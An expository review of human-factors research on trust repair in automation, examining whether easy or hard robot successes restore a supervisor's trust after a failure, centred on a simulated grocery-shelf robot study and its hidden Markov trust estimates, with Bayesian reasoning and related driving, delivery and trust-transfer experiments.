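# Whether Easy or Hard Successes Restore Human Trust in an Automated System After It Fails

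## Trust, reliance and recovery after a failure

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Much of the research concerns supervisors, who watch a machine do a job and can take over when they expect it to go wrong. After a failure, supervisors tend to trust the machine less and take over more often. Researchers call the recovery of trust "trust repair". An apology, an explanation or good performance afterwards may bring it about. Researchers disagree about how much good performance helps and whether the difficulty of the work matters.

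Suppose a robot picks objects off grocery shelves with a gripper and drops them into a bin it carries. A supervisor watches on camera and can stop the robot at any moment and steer the arm with a joystick. One can falls to the floor. The next ten pick-ups go well, but all ten cans stood in the open, and the eleventh stands behind an obstacle. The ten successes might make the supervisor readier to let the robot try it, or they might have been too easy to count. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) had people supervise a simulated robot doing this job, and its estimates are a main reason to think that easy successes might not count.

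### Trust and reliance

Much of the field follows *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A supervisor who knew in advance how each pick-up would end, or who lost nothing when a can fell, would not need to trust the system.

Reliance is the act of letting the system carry out the task, and intervention is the act of stopping it and taking over. Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points on a path from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Other factors can also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since a supervisor who is good with the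 joystick risks less by taking over than a clumsy one with the same opinion of the robot.

The shelf task clearly shows that people can rely on a robot even when they have little trust in it. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that supervisors with low trust still let the robot go ahead 97% of the time when nothing stood in the way, compared with 43% when something did. Their low trust would therefore be hard to detect from their behavior on the easy shelves alone.

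Trust and reliance can also recover at different speeds. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put drivers in a simulated self-driving car and twice had it swerve hard into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Reported trust fell immediately, then recovered gradually over several ratings. Drivers' eyes moved quickly to the road after the failure and returned about as quickly to the video they had been watching. The experimenters leave open whether this reflects a real difference between attitude and behaviour or just how they measured each.

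People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had correlated trust with dependence across people and found that the correlation was quite low on average. This may be because trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026).

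Designers should aim for calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can actually do, rather than treat restoring trust as good in itself. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Trust should recover if the robot dropped the can because of a passing glitch, but not if its gripper is worn out. With a worn gripper, a run of easy pick-ups that restored trust would do harm.

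Low trust also makes repair through performance harder because it leads supervisors to intervene. Once they take over, they can't see what the robot would have done, and it has no chance to produce the successes that might have raised their trust. Lee and See point out that operators can watch some kinds of automation, such as a display that marks possible targets, without relying on them, but can't do so with a machine that carries out the action itself.

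### What makes a task hard

"Hard" can mean that a person would find the task difficult, that the machine is likely to fail at it, or that a failure would be costly. Studies of trust use all three meanings and often mix them.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defined difficulty by how hard a task is for a person. Participants watched an AI tool draw diagrams from written instructions. An easy diagram had three boxes in a row, and a hard one had seven boxes and a fork, which would take a person longer to draw. The experimenters decided where the errors occurred, so it did not matter whether the hard diagrams were also harder for the software.

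For real systems, the tasks that people find hard can differ a good deal from those that the machine finds hard. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) ranked pictures by how hard they were for machines, using the confidence of a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) and the agreement among several classifiers. Human accuracy was only weakly related to either measure. A supervisor who judges difficulty by their own experience will therefore sometimes be impressed by a success that was easy for the machine and unimpressed by one that was hard for it.

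In the shelf task, a hard pick-up is one with an obstacle between the arm and the object. The experimenters set the robot to succeed on 75% of these pick-ups, against 97% on open shelves. "Hard" therefore means hard for the robot, and the visible obstacle lets the supervisor anticipate the difficulty. Mangalindan and colleagues describe these pick-ups as "high risk and high reward", which is a little misleading because only the chance of success differed. On either kind of shelf, a successful attempt earned three points and a failed one lost four.

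In the driving study, Ebinger and colleagues tried to raise the stakes in one drive by adding heavy rain and poor visibility and telling participants that half their pay depended on how well the drive went. Average trust was 3.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.72 in a sunny drive, and drivers took the wheel an average of 3.3 times rather than 1.3. But the car also drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times in the rain. Drivers may have trusted it less because more was at stake or because it was driving worse, and the study's design cannot separate the two explanations.

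This distinction matters for trust repair. If success on obstructed shelves restores trust, the cause might be that the robot often fails there, or that the supervisor would also find the job fiddly. An experiment that makes tasks hard in only one of these ways could easily produce a different result without contradicting the shelf study.

### Two asymmetries

People who call trust "asymmetric" may mean that failures change trust more than successes do, or that successes on hard tasks change it more than successes on easy ones. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call the first effect negativity bias and found it in their experiment. Neither claim implies the other.

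Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100. Dropping a can lowers it by 20 points, and each later success raises it by 2, whichever shelf the can is on. A failure then has ten times the effect of a success, but ten easy pick-ups still restore all the lost trust. Now suppose that dropping a can lowers trust by 5 points, a hard success raises it by 5 and an easy success leaves it unchanged. A failure and a hard success cancel out, so there is no bias towards failures among hard tasks, but no number of easy pick-ups will restore the supervisor's trust.

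An experiment showing that trust falls faster than it rises does not establish whether easy successes help restore it. To find out, researchers have to vary the difficulty of the successes after a failure.

### Ratings, interventions and bets

The oldest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, and most studies have asked only once, at the end. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) concedes that such questionnaires may miss changes from moment to moment. Trust repair consists of these changes, so the timing of the questions matters. Yang and colleagues had 75 people mark their trust on a sliding scale after each of 40 trials, which gives a change in trust for every success and failure from the second trial on. Asking this often is practical when a trial means choosing between two pictures, but less so when the person is busy supervising a robot, and Mangalindan and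 colleagues asked only when the robot had finished a shelf. Even well-timed ratings are reports of an attitude, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to an AI's written reasoning, cites several findings that such reports do not reliably predict what people do.

Each time a supervisor lets the robot continue or stops it, the choice has consequences. From a long record of these choices, researchers can estimate a hidden trust state, a level of trust that a model infers from behaviour alone, without asking supervisors how much they trust the robot. But supervisors also respond to the shelf in front of them, their workload and their skill with the joystick, and the model has to separate these influences from trust. Easy shelves provide very little evidence because nearly everyone lets the robot proceed. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023),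 in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, treat reliance as a stand-in for trust that generally rises with it, though the strength of the relationship varies widely.

Bets can measure how likely a person thinks a tool is to succeed. In the diagram study, participants could bid for the chance to use the AI tool on a task that paid $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. For a person indifferent to risk, that is $0.50 times the probability of success, so a bid of $0.25 means they expect the tool to succeed half the time. Most people are not indifferent to risk, so a low bid can reflect caution as well as doubt about the tool.

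Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used a simpler wager. Participants bet $2 either on a robot putting a bottle in the trash or on a coin flip, then rated their confidence in the choice from 1 to 5. The score is the confidence rating, made negative if they chose the coin. The experimenters call this measure strictly objective, which seems too strong. Money is at stake only in the choice between robot and coin, and that choice shows only whether the person thinks the robot's chance of success is above or below 50%. Any finer detail comes from the confidence rating, which is still self-reported.

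Bets have other limits as a measure of trust. Participants win by guessing what the experimenters will count as a success, which may not be what they would accept from their own robot. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, 42% of those who saw it thought it had done the job. Over the whole study, though, only 6% disagreed with the official verdict, so the effect is probably small. Participants also watched videos and could not stop the robot, whereas a real supervisor might have stepped in at the first sign of trouble and never seen the recovery. Finally, a bet measures a belief about success, which Lee and See treat as an influence on trust rather than as trust itself.

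### The pasteurisation plant

Research on how trust recovers goes back to an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump failed at trial 26 and again at trial 40. Yang and colleagues report that trust rose slowly while the pump worked, dropped sharply at both faults and then recovered gradually. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation from the same project, also found that the effects of faults spread over several trials. Trust did not always recover fully, which Lee and See attribute partly to operators switching to manual control, after which they could no longer observe the automation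 working.

Lee and Moray turned the pattern into an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give in this form:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust in trial t. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. The weights A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust, φ₂ and φ₃ carry over some of the previous trial's performance and fault, and a(t) is random noise. Trust returns gradually because of φ₁, the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If φ₁ were 0.8, for example, about half of a sudden drop in trust would remain three trials later, other things being equal.

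Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that nothing in the model explains why trust should be a sum of these terms, and that it fits only the experiment it came from. The model also has no term for difficulty, so good output on ten open shelves raises predicted trust by as much as good output on ten obstructed ones.

Later work has led to three views of how those ten easy pick-ups affect trust. The first is that only hard successes repair trust, so the supervisor is as wary of the eleventh can as if the ten had never happened. The second is that any success repairs trust, even an easy one, and a short run of them may be enough. The third is that failures outweigh later successes, so trust returns slowly or only in part, however hard the cans were to reach.

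## The case that only hard successes restore trust

The main evidence that only hard successes repair trust is the shelf experiment. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that a successful easy pick-up never moved a supervisor from low trust to high, while a successful hard one did so 64% of the time. They inferred these figures from when supervisors interrupted the robot, rather than asking them about their trust, so the estimates depend heavily on how the model works and how often supervisors were in low trust to begin with.

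### The shelf experiment

The experimenters recruited 39 first- and second-year college students, most of them from outside engineering, and paid each $15 for about an hour. They excluded six who were inattentive, kept checking their phones or could not follow the instructions, and analysed the data from the other 33.

Each student read a description of the task, watched a video of the robot at work and practised with the joystick. The experimenters told the students that the robot could usually recognise a difficult pick-up and adjust, and that it might sometimes ask for help. During practice, they asked the students to interrupt now and then so that everyone knew how.

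Each student then supervised 71 pick-ups, 41 easy and 30 hard. The robot asked for help on 10% of the easy ones and 33% of the hard ones, and the student did those with the joystick. On the rest, the robot set out to collect the object alone, and the student could let it go ahead or interrupt before the attempt.

Easy and hard pick-ups came in random order. In many earlier experiments on trust in robots, people completed one block of trials with a reliable robot and another with an unreliable one. Those experiments show that reliability matters, but little about how a single success or failure affects trust. Because the order was random, a wary student was as likely as a trusting one to face a hard pick-up next. But students still decided whether to let the robot try, so those with low trust saw it succeed at a hard pick-up only when they had allowed the attempt.

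The experimenters told the students to score as many points as they could. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4, a request for help earned 1, and an interruption earned nothing. The robot succeeded on 97% of easy pick-ups and 75% of hard ones, so letting it try earned an average of 2.79 points on an easy pick-up (0.97 × 3 − 0.03 × 4) and 1.25 on a hard one. A student who knew these success rates and cared only about points would never have interrupted. Interrupting made sense only for someone who thought the robot's chance of success was below four in seven, or about 57%.

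Students interrupted 0.6% of the easy attempts and 18% of the hard ones. Under these payoffs, an interruption is a fairly strong sign of doubt, although some students may have interrupted because they disliked watching cans fall.

### How the model infers trust

Mangalindan and colleagues used an input-output hidden Markov model, a method that Bengio and Frasconi developed for learning how one sequence of events gives rise to another. The output is whether the student relies on the robot or interrupts it at each pick-up. The inputs are the difficulty of the pick-up, the robot's choice to try or to ask for help, and the outcome. The model connects the inputs to the output through a hidden trust state, which the experimenters limited to two levels, high and low.

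The model consists of two sets of probabilities, plus a starting value for trust:

- P(reliance | trust, difficulty, robot's action) is the chance that the student lets the robot go ahead.
- P(next trust | current trust, experience, difficulty, robot's action) is the transition probability, the chance that trust moves to the other level or stays where it is.

In a Markov model, the next level of trust depends only on the current level and on what has just happened. So a student whose trust has been low for twenty pick-ups has the same chance of recovering after the next success as one whose trust has been low for only one.

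"Experience" is either good or bad. A success by the robot counts as good and a failure as bad. An interruption also counts as bad, even though the robot has not failed, because the student presumably stepped in expecting it to fail. A request for help counts as good on a hard pick-up but bad on an easy one, which the robot should be able to do alone.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a student is in high trust when the robot starts a hard pick-up. In the fitted model, students in high trust let it go ahead 94% of the time, and students in low trust 43% of the time. If this student lets it go ahead, the chance that she is in high trust rises to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.43), or 69%. If the robot then succeeds, the chance rises to 89%, because high trust stays high and low trust becomes high with probability 0.64. If she interrupts instead, that choice alone lowers the chance to about 10%.

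When the pick-up is easy, students let the robot go ahead 100% of the time if their trust is high and 97% if it is low. A student's decision to rely on the robot therefore raises the chance that her trust is high only from 50% to 51%. The success that follows leaves that chance at 51%, because the estimated probability that an easy success restores trust is zero.

The experimenters estimated all these probabilities together with a version of the Baum-Welch algorithm, which starts with a guess at each one. The algorithm uses each student's whole record to calculate how likely she was to be in high trust at each pick-up. It then uses these results to update each guess. For example, the new estimate of the probability that an easy success moves a student from low trust to high is the expected number of easy successes that did so, divided by the expected number that began with a student in low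 trust. The algorithm repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

Easy pick-ups provide almost no evidence about trust while they are happening, so their effect has to be measured at the hard pick-ups before and after them. If easy successes repaired trust, a student who interrupted one hard pick-up would be less likely to interrupt the next after watching more easy successes in between. An estimate of zero means that the model fitted the records best when easy successes had no effect on trust.

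### The estimates

The table gives the estimated transition probabilities, with standard errors in brackets.

| What happened | Low trust becomes high | High trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Easy success | 0 (0.09) | 0 (0.04) |
| Hard success | 0.64 (0.27) | 0 (0.04) |
| Easy failure or interruption | 0 (0.56) | 0.71 (0.19) |
| Hard failure or interruption | 0.12 (0.30) | 0.33 (0.07) |
| Request for help, easy | 0 (0.34) | 0 (0.11) |
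| Request for help, hard | 0.13 (0.17) | 0 (0.06) |

Students had an estimated 82% chance of high trust in the robot at the first pick-up. The reliance probabilities have standard errors of 2 percentage points or less, except the 43% for hard pick-ups when trust was low, which has a standard error of 15 points.

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that easy successes do little or nothing to repair trust. In their discussion, they claim only that hard successes raise trust more than easy ones do, a result they say they expected. The view that only hard successes restore trust requires the first, stronger claim.

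They find the effect of asking for help more surprising. Their explanation is that a wary supervisor already expects the robot to fail at a hard pick-up, and so takes the request as a sign of caution. That is plausible, but the table gives it little support. The estimate for asking for help is 0.13 with an error of 0.17, almost the same as the 0.12 for a hard failure or interruption, which is unlikely to reassure a supervisor.

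Few of the events behind the 0.12 were failures, which makes the figure less surprising. Students with low trust interrupted 57% of hard attempts. They let the other 43% go ahead, and a quarter of those failed, or 11% of all attempts. So more than four in five of their "bad experiences" on hard pick-ups were their own interruptions. In both rows, the student usually had to steer the arm around the obstacle, which may have given some students more sympathy for the robot. The errors on these estimates are too large to tell whether the 0.12 needs explaining.

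The mixture is less of a problem for students whose trust was high. They interrupted only 6% of hard attempts, so about four in five of their bad experiences were real failures. The 0.33 in the right-hand column therefore mostly reflects dropped cans and collisions.

### The check against trust ratings

A hidden state that predicts interruptions could be boredom or a liking for the joystick rather than trust. To find out, the experimenters compared it with the students' own ratings of their trust, given from 0 to 10 after each shelf. They kept these ratings out of the fit, which makes the comparison a fair test.

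The median probability of high trust, according to the model, rose with the rating. The experimenters fitted an S-shaped curve to the medians:

P(high trust) = 0.8849 / (1 + e^(−1.184(r − 2.932)))

Here r is the student's rating. The curve gives 46% at a rating of 3, 81% at 5, and 88% at both 7 and 10. Nobody gave a rating below 3. The hidden state therefore separates students who rated their trust at 3 or 4 from everyone else, but it barely distinguishes a 6 from a 10.

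Students also rated how much they had relied on the robot, and the median rating was roughly 0.63r + 3.27, where r is the trust rating. This formula gives a reliance rating of about 5 for a student who rated her trust at 3. That agrees with the model, in which people with low trust still let the robot do most of the work.

The median estimate of the hidden state rises with the ratings, so it is reasonable to call the state trust. Mangalindan and colleagues go further and call the state "isomorphic" to the ratings, which in mathematics means an exact one-to-one correspondence. Rising medians don't show that, especially when the estimates scatter widely at the middle ratings. The fitted model was also useful, since a robot that used it to decide when to ask for help scored better with new participants.

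Neither result is direct evidence about the effect of easy successes. There were several pick-ups between ratings, and the experimenters did not report whether ratings rose more after shelves with many hard successes than after shelves with many easy ones.

### How uncertain the zero is

The standard errors come from the Laplace approximation, which treats the likelihood near its peak as a bell curve. A sharp peak means that the data pin the estimate down, so the error is small. The Hessian matrix H, the second derivatives of the log-likelihood, measures the sharpness, and the standard errors should be the square roots of the diagonal of (−H)⁻¹. The paper prints the formula as

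e = √diag(−H)

without the inverse. Taken literally, this would give the largest "errors" to the estimates with the most data behind them, because more data makes the peak sharper.

The printed errors are instead smaller for more common events. Successes in high trust were the most common events in the experiment and have errors of 0.04, while easy failures in low trust, which must have been among the rarest, have an error of 0.56. The experimenters probably used the inverse in their calculation but left it out of the formula, in which case the errors in the table don't need correcting.

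They are still rough. A quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so an error of 0.56 means the approximation has failed and the data provide almost no information about that event. The approximation is also unreliable for the estimate that matters most here, because a bell curve centred on zero puts half its weight on negative probabilities, which are impossible.

If we take the standard errors at face value anyway, two standard errors above the estimate for an easy success is 0.18, and two standard errors below the estimate for a hard success is 0.10. The ranges overlap, but the gap between the estimates is a little over twice its own standard error if the two errors are independent. This is decent evidence that a hard success restores more trust than an easy one, but much weaker evidence that an easy success restores none.

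Even a small effect would matter because easy successes are common. If each one restored trust with probability 0.18, ten in a row would restore it 86% of the time, about as often as two hard successes at the estimated probability of 0.64 each. At 0.09, ten easy successes would still restore it 61% of the time. The experiment's figures are therefore largely compatible with the belief that the ten easy pick-ups from the introduction helped a good deal.

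The uncertainty is large mainly because students were seldom in low trust. They interrupted 18% of hard attempts overall, and the fitted rates are 6% in high trust and 57% in low trust, so they must have been in low trust for about a quarter of those attempts. The robot began roughly 660 hard pick-ups across the 33 students, so about 165 were in low trust. Students allowed 43% of those, and three-quarters of the ones they allowed succeeded. The estimate of 0.64 therefore rests on about 50 hard successes, fewer than two per student, and even for these, low trust can only be inferred from the model. The estimate for easy successes in low trust is tighter because the same calculation gives around 280 of them.

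Long runs of easy successes were even rarer. Because 58% of pick-ups were easy and the order was random, an easy run lasted between two and three pick-ups on average, and fewer than one starting point in 200 would have led to ten in a row. The rarity of long runs would not matter if each success in a run had the same independent chance of restoring trust, as the model requires. But a supervisor might remain distrustful after two easy successes and regain trust after the eighth. This effect would rarely have had a chance to appear in the experiment, and the model cannot represent it.

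A model with only two levels of trust can also miss gradual change. If a student's trust rises slightly after each easy success but she does not yet act differently at the next obstacle, she looks the same as a student whose trust has not changed. Mangalindan and colleagues acknowledge that such models need so much data that researchers usually limit them to two levels. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) instead uses a linear model, in which trust can change by degrees.

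The experimenters also pooled all 33 records, as if one person with fixed habits had produced them. Suppose five students never came to trust the robot, while the rest recovered their trust after a few successes of any kind. Those five would watch many easy successes without gaining trust, which would pull the pooled estimate for easy successes towards zero, even though that estimate would describe few of the others. They would affect the estimate for hard successes less, because they would interrupt most of the hard attempts. Estimating each student separately would help, but 71 pick-ups per person are probably too few.

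All the participants were also young students working with a simulated robot for a flat fee. Staff in a real shop, who are responsible for breakages, might take longer to trust the robot again after it drops a can, or might learn sooner that it rarely has trouble with open shelves.

### An earlier version and a delivery robot

The same researchers, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, had run a smaller version of the experiment, which they presented at a conference in 2023 in *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. It had nine participants and the same mix of 41 easy and 30 hard pick-ups. The payoffs were slightly smaller than in the later experiment, at 2 points for a success and −3 for a failure, and the robot was better at hard pick-ups than it was in the later one.

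| | 2023 (9 participants) | 2024 (33 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's success rate, hard pick-ups | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Requests for help, hard pick-ups | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Reliance in low trust, easy | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reliance in low trust, hard | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Low to high after easy success | 0 | 0 |
| Low to high after hard success | 1 | 0.64 |
| Low to high after hard request for help | 0.44 | 0.13 |
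| Low to high after hard failure or interruption | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| High to low after easy failure or interruption | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| High to low after hard failure or interruption | 1 | 0.33 |

The reliance probabilities and the estimate of zero for easy successes hardly changed between the two experiments. The best reason to take that zero seriously is that it appeared in two data sets with different success rates and payoffs. The other transition probabilities changed a great deal. The effect of asking for help fell by more than two-thirds, and hard failures did more damage than easy ones in the first experiment but less in the second. With nine people, an estimate of exactly 1 may rest on a handful of episodes.

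The two experiments' agreement on zero is also less independent than it looks, because both used the same task, random order and two-level model, so any bias in that method would appear in both. According to the conference paper, the pooled estimates also missed that some participants lost trust easily, often interrupted even easy pick-ups and might need more trials to recover.

A later experiment from the same laboratory is harder to reconcile with a strict zero. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) had people deliver medicine in a simulated hospital by either letting a robot drive itself or steering it. Easy deliveries went to one room and hard ones to several. The researchers recruited 19 adults online and used data from 16, each of whom completed 60 trials. In the fitted model, which again had two levels of trust, a successful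 delivery moved trust from low to high with probability 0.21.

The 0.21 probability covers easy and hard deliveries together, because the experimenters' model lets difficulty affect whether people send the robot but not how their trust changes. It could mean that any success has about a one-in-five chance of restoring trust. It could equally mean that deliveries to a single room never restored trust and deliveries to several rooms were about twice as likely as the average to restore it. Refitting the model to the same data with difficulty included in the trust step would probably show which is right.

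The delivery task differed from the shelf task in other ways that may have held trust down. A successful delivery earned 50 points and a failure lost 100, and the robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average. Delivering by hand earned a guaranteed 30. People were therefore right to distrust the robot, at least if they did not mind the extra work. A differently named robot also appeared in each trial, so any trust regained was in the fleet rather than in the robot that had failed.

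The robot was just as likely to succeed at delivering to several rooms as to one. Participants still treated the longer job as riskier and sent the robot less often, 46% of the time compared with 51% when trust was low, and 91% compared with 100% when trust was high. In the shelf task, the obstacle did make failure more likely, so a success there was better evidence that the robot could cope.

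## Why a hard success should tell a supervisor more

The estimates from the shelf experiment are uncertain, but there is a separate reason to expect hard successes to restore more trust than easy ones. Nearly any robot can lift a can off an open shelf, so a supervisor learns little about a robot's ability from watching it do so. Far fewer robots can reach around an obstacle. A supervisor who follows the rules of probability should therefore raise her estimate of the robot's ability more after a hard success than after an easy one, and she can calculate the difference with simple arithmetic.

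### Weighing one outcome

Suppose the supervisor thinks the robot is either capable or poor and isn't sure which. Her odds on "capable" are the probability that it is capable divided by the probability that it is poor, so 80% against 20% gives odds of 4. Bayes' rule gives her odds after she has watched a pick-up:

new odds = old odds × P(outcome | capable) / P(outcome | poor)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a capable robot and a poor one would produce the outcome equally often, the ratio is 1 and her odds should not change. An outcome is diagnostic when its ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

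The success rates in this table are invented, but they are not far from those of the shelf robot.

| Outcome | Capable robot | Poor robot | Effect on the odds of "capable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy success | 99% | 95% | multiplied by 1.04 |
| Hard success | 90% | 50% | multiplied by 1.8 |
| Easy failure | 1% | 5% | divided by 5 |
| Hard failure | 10% | 50% | divided by 5 |

A failure divides her odds by five, whichever shelf the can was on. Each easy success multiplies them by only 1.042 (the unrounded ratio), so it takes about 39 easy successes to undo one failure, while three hard successes are more than enough.

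The supervisor in the introduction sees the robot drop one can and then make ten easy pick-ups. If she starts out 80% sure that the robot is capable, her confidence falls to 44% after the dropped can and recovers to only 55% after the ten easy successes. A single hard success instead would have raised it to 59%.

Her trust shows both of the asymmetries described earlier, between failures and successes and between hard successes and easy ones, but she is not biased, because she has only applied Bayes' rule. Failures have a large effect because they are rare. Before an easy pick-up, when she is 80% sure, she expects a success with probability 98.2%. A success would raise her confidence by about 0.65 percentage points and a failure would lower it by about 36. These changes cancel exactly when weighted by their probabilities. If she expected the next pick-up to raise her trust on average, she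 should have raised it already. So the larger effect of failures, which Yang and colleagues call negativity bias, need not be a mistake. To show that it is one, researchers would have to compare the changes in trust with those that would follow from the likelihood ratios.

The argument supports the claim that hard successes restore more trust, but not that only hard successes restore it. An easy success has a ratio of exactly 1 only if poor robots succeed on open shelves as often as capable ones. In the example, one hard success counts as much as about 14 easy ones. If the shelf experiment's estimate of 0.64 for a hard success were right, a fourteenth of that, for an easy success, would be about 0.05. The experiment could not have distinguished an effect that small from zero, which was its estimate for an easy success.

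The figure of 14 also depends on how bad the supervisor thinks a poor robot would be. If she believes a poor robot would drop one can in five from an open shelf, each easy success multiplies her odds that the robot is good by 1.24, and eight of them undo a hard failure. Two supervisors who watch the same robot can reasonably disagree about how strongly ten easy pick-ups suggest it is good, because they may assume different drop rates for a poor robot.

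### Doubts about routine work

A hard success tells a supervisor no more than an easy one if the fault she suspects has nothing to do with difficulty. Suppose she suspects a loose wire that makes the gripper open at random on one pick-up in ten. A sound robot succeeds on 99% of easy pick-ups and 90% of hard ones. The loose wire would cut both rates by a tenth, to 89.1% and 81%. The likelihood ratio of a sound robot to a faulty one after a success is therefore 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for both easy and hard pick-ups. If she waited for hard successes, she would ignore equally good evidence from easy ones.

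Failures, however, now differ a great deal in how much they lower the odds that the robot is sound. Dropping a can from an open shelf divides those odds by about 11, because a sound robot almost never does that, while dropping one behind an obstacle divides them by only 1.9. It takes about 23 successes, on either kind of shelf, to undo the failure on the open shelf and about six to undo the one behind an obstacle.

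An easy success can sometimes tell a supervisor more than a hard one. A robot might slow down and check its grip near obstacles but rush when the shelf is open. If the supervisor worries that it rushes too much, hard pick-ups shouldn't reassure her, however many there are, because they would go equally well whether she is right or wrong. She would need to see a long run of easy pick-ups without errors.

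The type of failure gives some indication of which doubt is reasonable. If the robot knocks over a can behind an obstacle, that suggests it can't reach around things, while a can slipping from its gripper in the open suggests a fault. Trust would reasonably return fastest after successes at the kind of job that went wrong. The model fitted to the shelf experiment can't test this, because its low-trust state is the same however a student entered it.

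### How people judge ability

*A Schematic Model of Dispositional Attribution in Interpersonal Perception* (Reeder and Brewer, 1979) argues that when people judge one another, they treat ability as a limit on what someone can do. A strong chess player can beat a master but can also lose to a beginner through tiredness or lack of effort, whereas a weak player can't beat a master. One brilliant game is therefore better evidence of a player's ability than one bad game.

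Judgments of honesty follow the opposite pattern in their account. A single fraud outweighs many honest dealings because dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, whereas honest people seldom cheat. Skowronski and Carlston (1987), in *Social Judgment and Social Memory*, explained both patterns by how diagnostic each behaviour is. They found that people gave more weight to good performances when judging ability and to bad acts when judging honesty.

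This work supports the idea that a hard success is especially informative. But it also implies that a person judging ability should forgive a failure fairly easily, which fits less well with the finding that trust in machines falls faster than it rises. One possible explanation is that people excuse a player's bad game by supposing that the player wasn't trying, but they can't excuse a robot gripper that way. Another is that supervisors often want to know whether a machine is dependable, and dependability is more like honesty than ability. An undependable robot still works properly most of the time, so one more success does little to show that a robot is dependable.

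*A Unified Bi-Directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) builds the idea of a limit into a model of trust. Each task requires a certain level of capability, and the person believes that the robot's capability lies between a lower and an upper bound. Trust in the robot for a task is the probability that its capability meets the requirement. Broadly, successes raise the lower bound and failures reduce the upper bound.

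In a simplified model, a robot's capability lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the supervisor thinks every value from 0.3 to 0.9 is equally likely. An open shelf requires a capability of 0.2 and an obstructed one requires 0.6. She gives the robot a 50% chance on the obstructed shelf, since half of her range lies above 0.6. Ten successes on the open shelf don't change her trust, because every value she considers possible is already above 0.2. One success on the obstructed shelf rules out every value below 0.6. It also doubles her trust in the robot on a harder shelf that requires 0.8, from one in six to one in three.

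It would be rational for easy successes to have no effect at all on a supervisor's trust if the supervisor had never doubted the robot on open shelves. The students in the shelf experiment may have had no such doubts, since even the wary ones almost always let the robot try an open shelf. But the payoffs favoured letting it try, so a student with some doubts would have done the same.

The simplified version also doesn't allow for luck. A robot that fails at difficulty 0.6 and later succeeds at the same difficulty contradicts it, so a usable model has to let capable robots sometimes fail and poor ones sometimes succeed. Easy successes then regain a little of their value as evidence of the robot's capability.

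### From hard tasks to easy ones

If people think of ability as a limit, they should trust a robot that manages a hard task to do easier ones, but seeing it manage an easy task should not lead them to trust it with harder ones. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether trust transfers this way with 32 people, most of them in their twenties. Each person watched a real robot do household tasks in a lab set up like a studio apartment and rode in a simulated self-driving car in virtual reality.

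Each setting had 12 tasks. The robot fetched objects or moved about the room, and the car parked or drove in traffic. Participants first sorted the tasks into easy and hard, so "hard" means hard in the participant's opinion. They agreed closely. For example, moving to the table was easy, following a person was hard, and merging into a lane became hard when other cars were present. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to do each of three tasks, watched it succeed at two other tasks or fail at both, and rated their trust again for the first three.

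The main measure was the gap between a person's rating for a task they had just watched and their rating for one they had not. In the car, the gap averaged 1.25 points when people had watched hard successes and then rated easier tasks, and 2.43 points when they had watched easy successes and then rated harder ones. Soh and colleagues conclude that trust spreads from hard tasks to easy ones but not from easy to hard. After failures, distrust appeared to spread more to harder tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

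The household results are harder to interpret. The paper gives a gap of 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, but the same sentence and the figure's caption describe the opposite pattern. The two numbers were probably swapped, since the car results and the rest of the paper are consistent with the written description. Each comparison also has only about 16 people.

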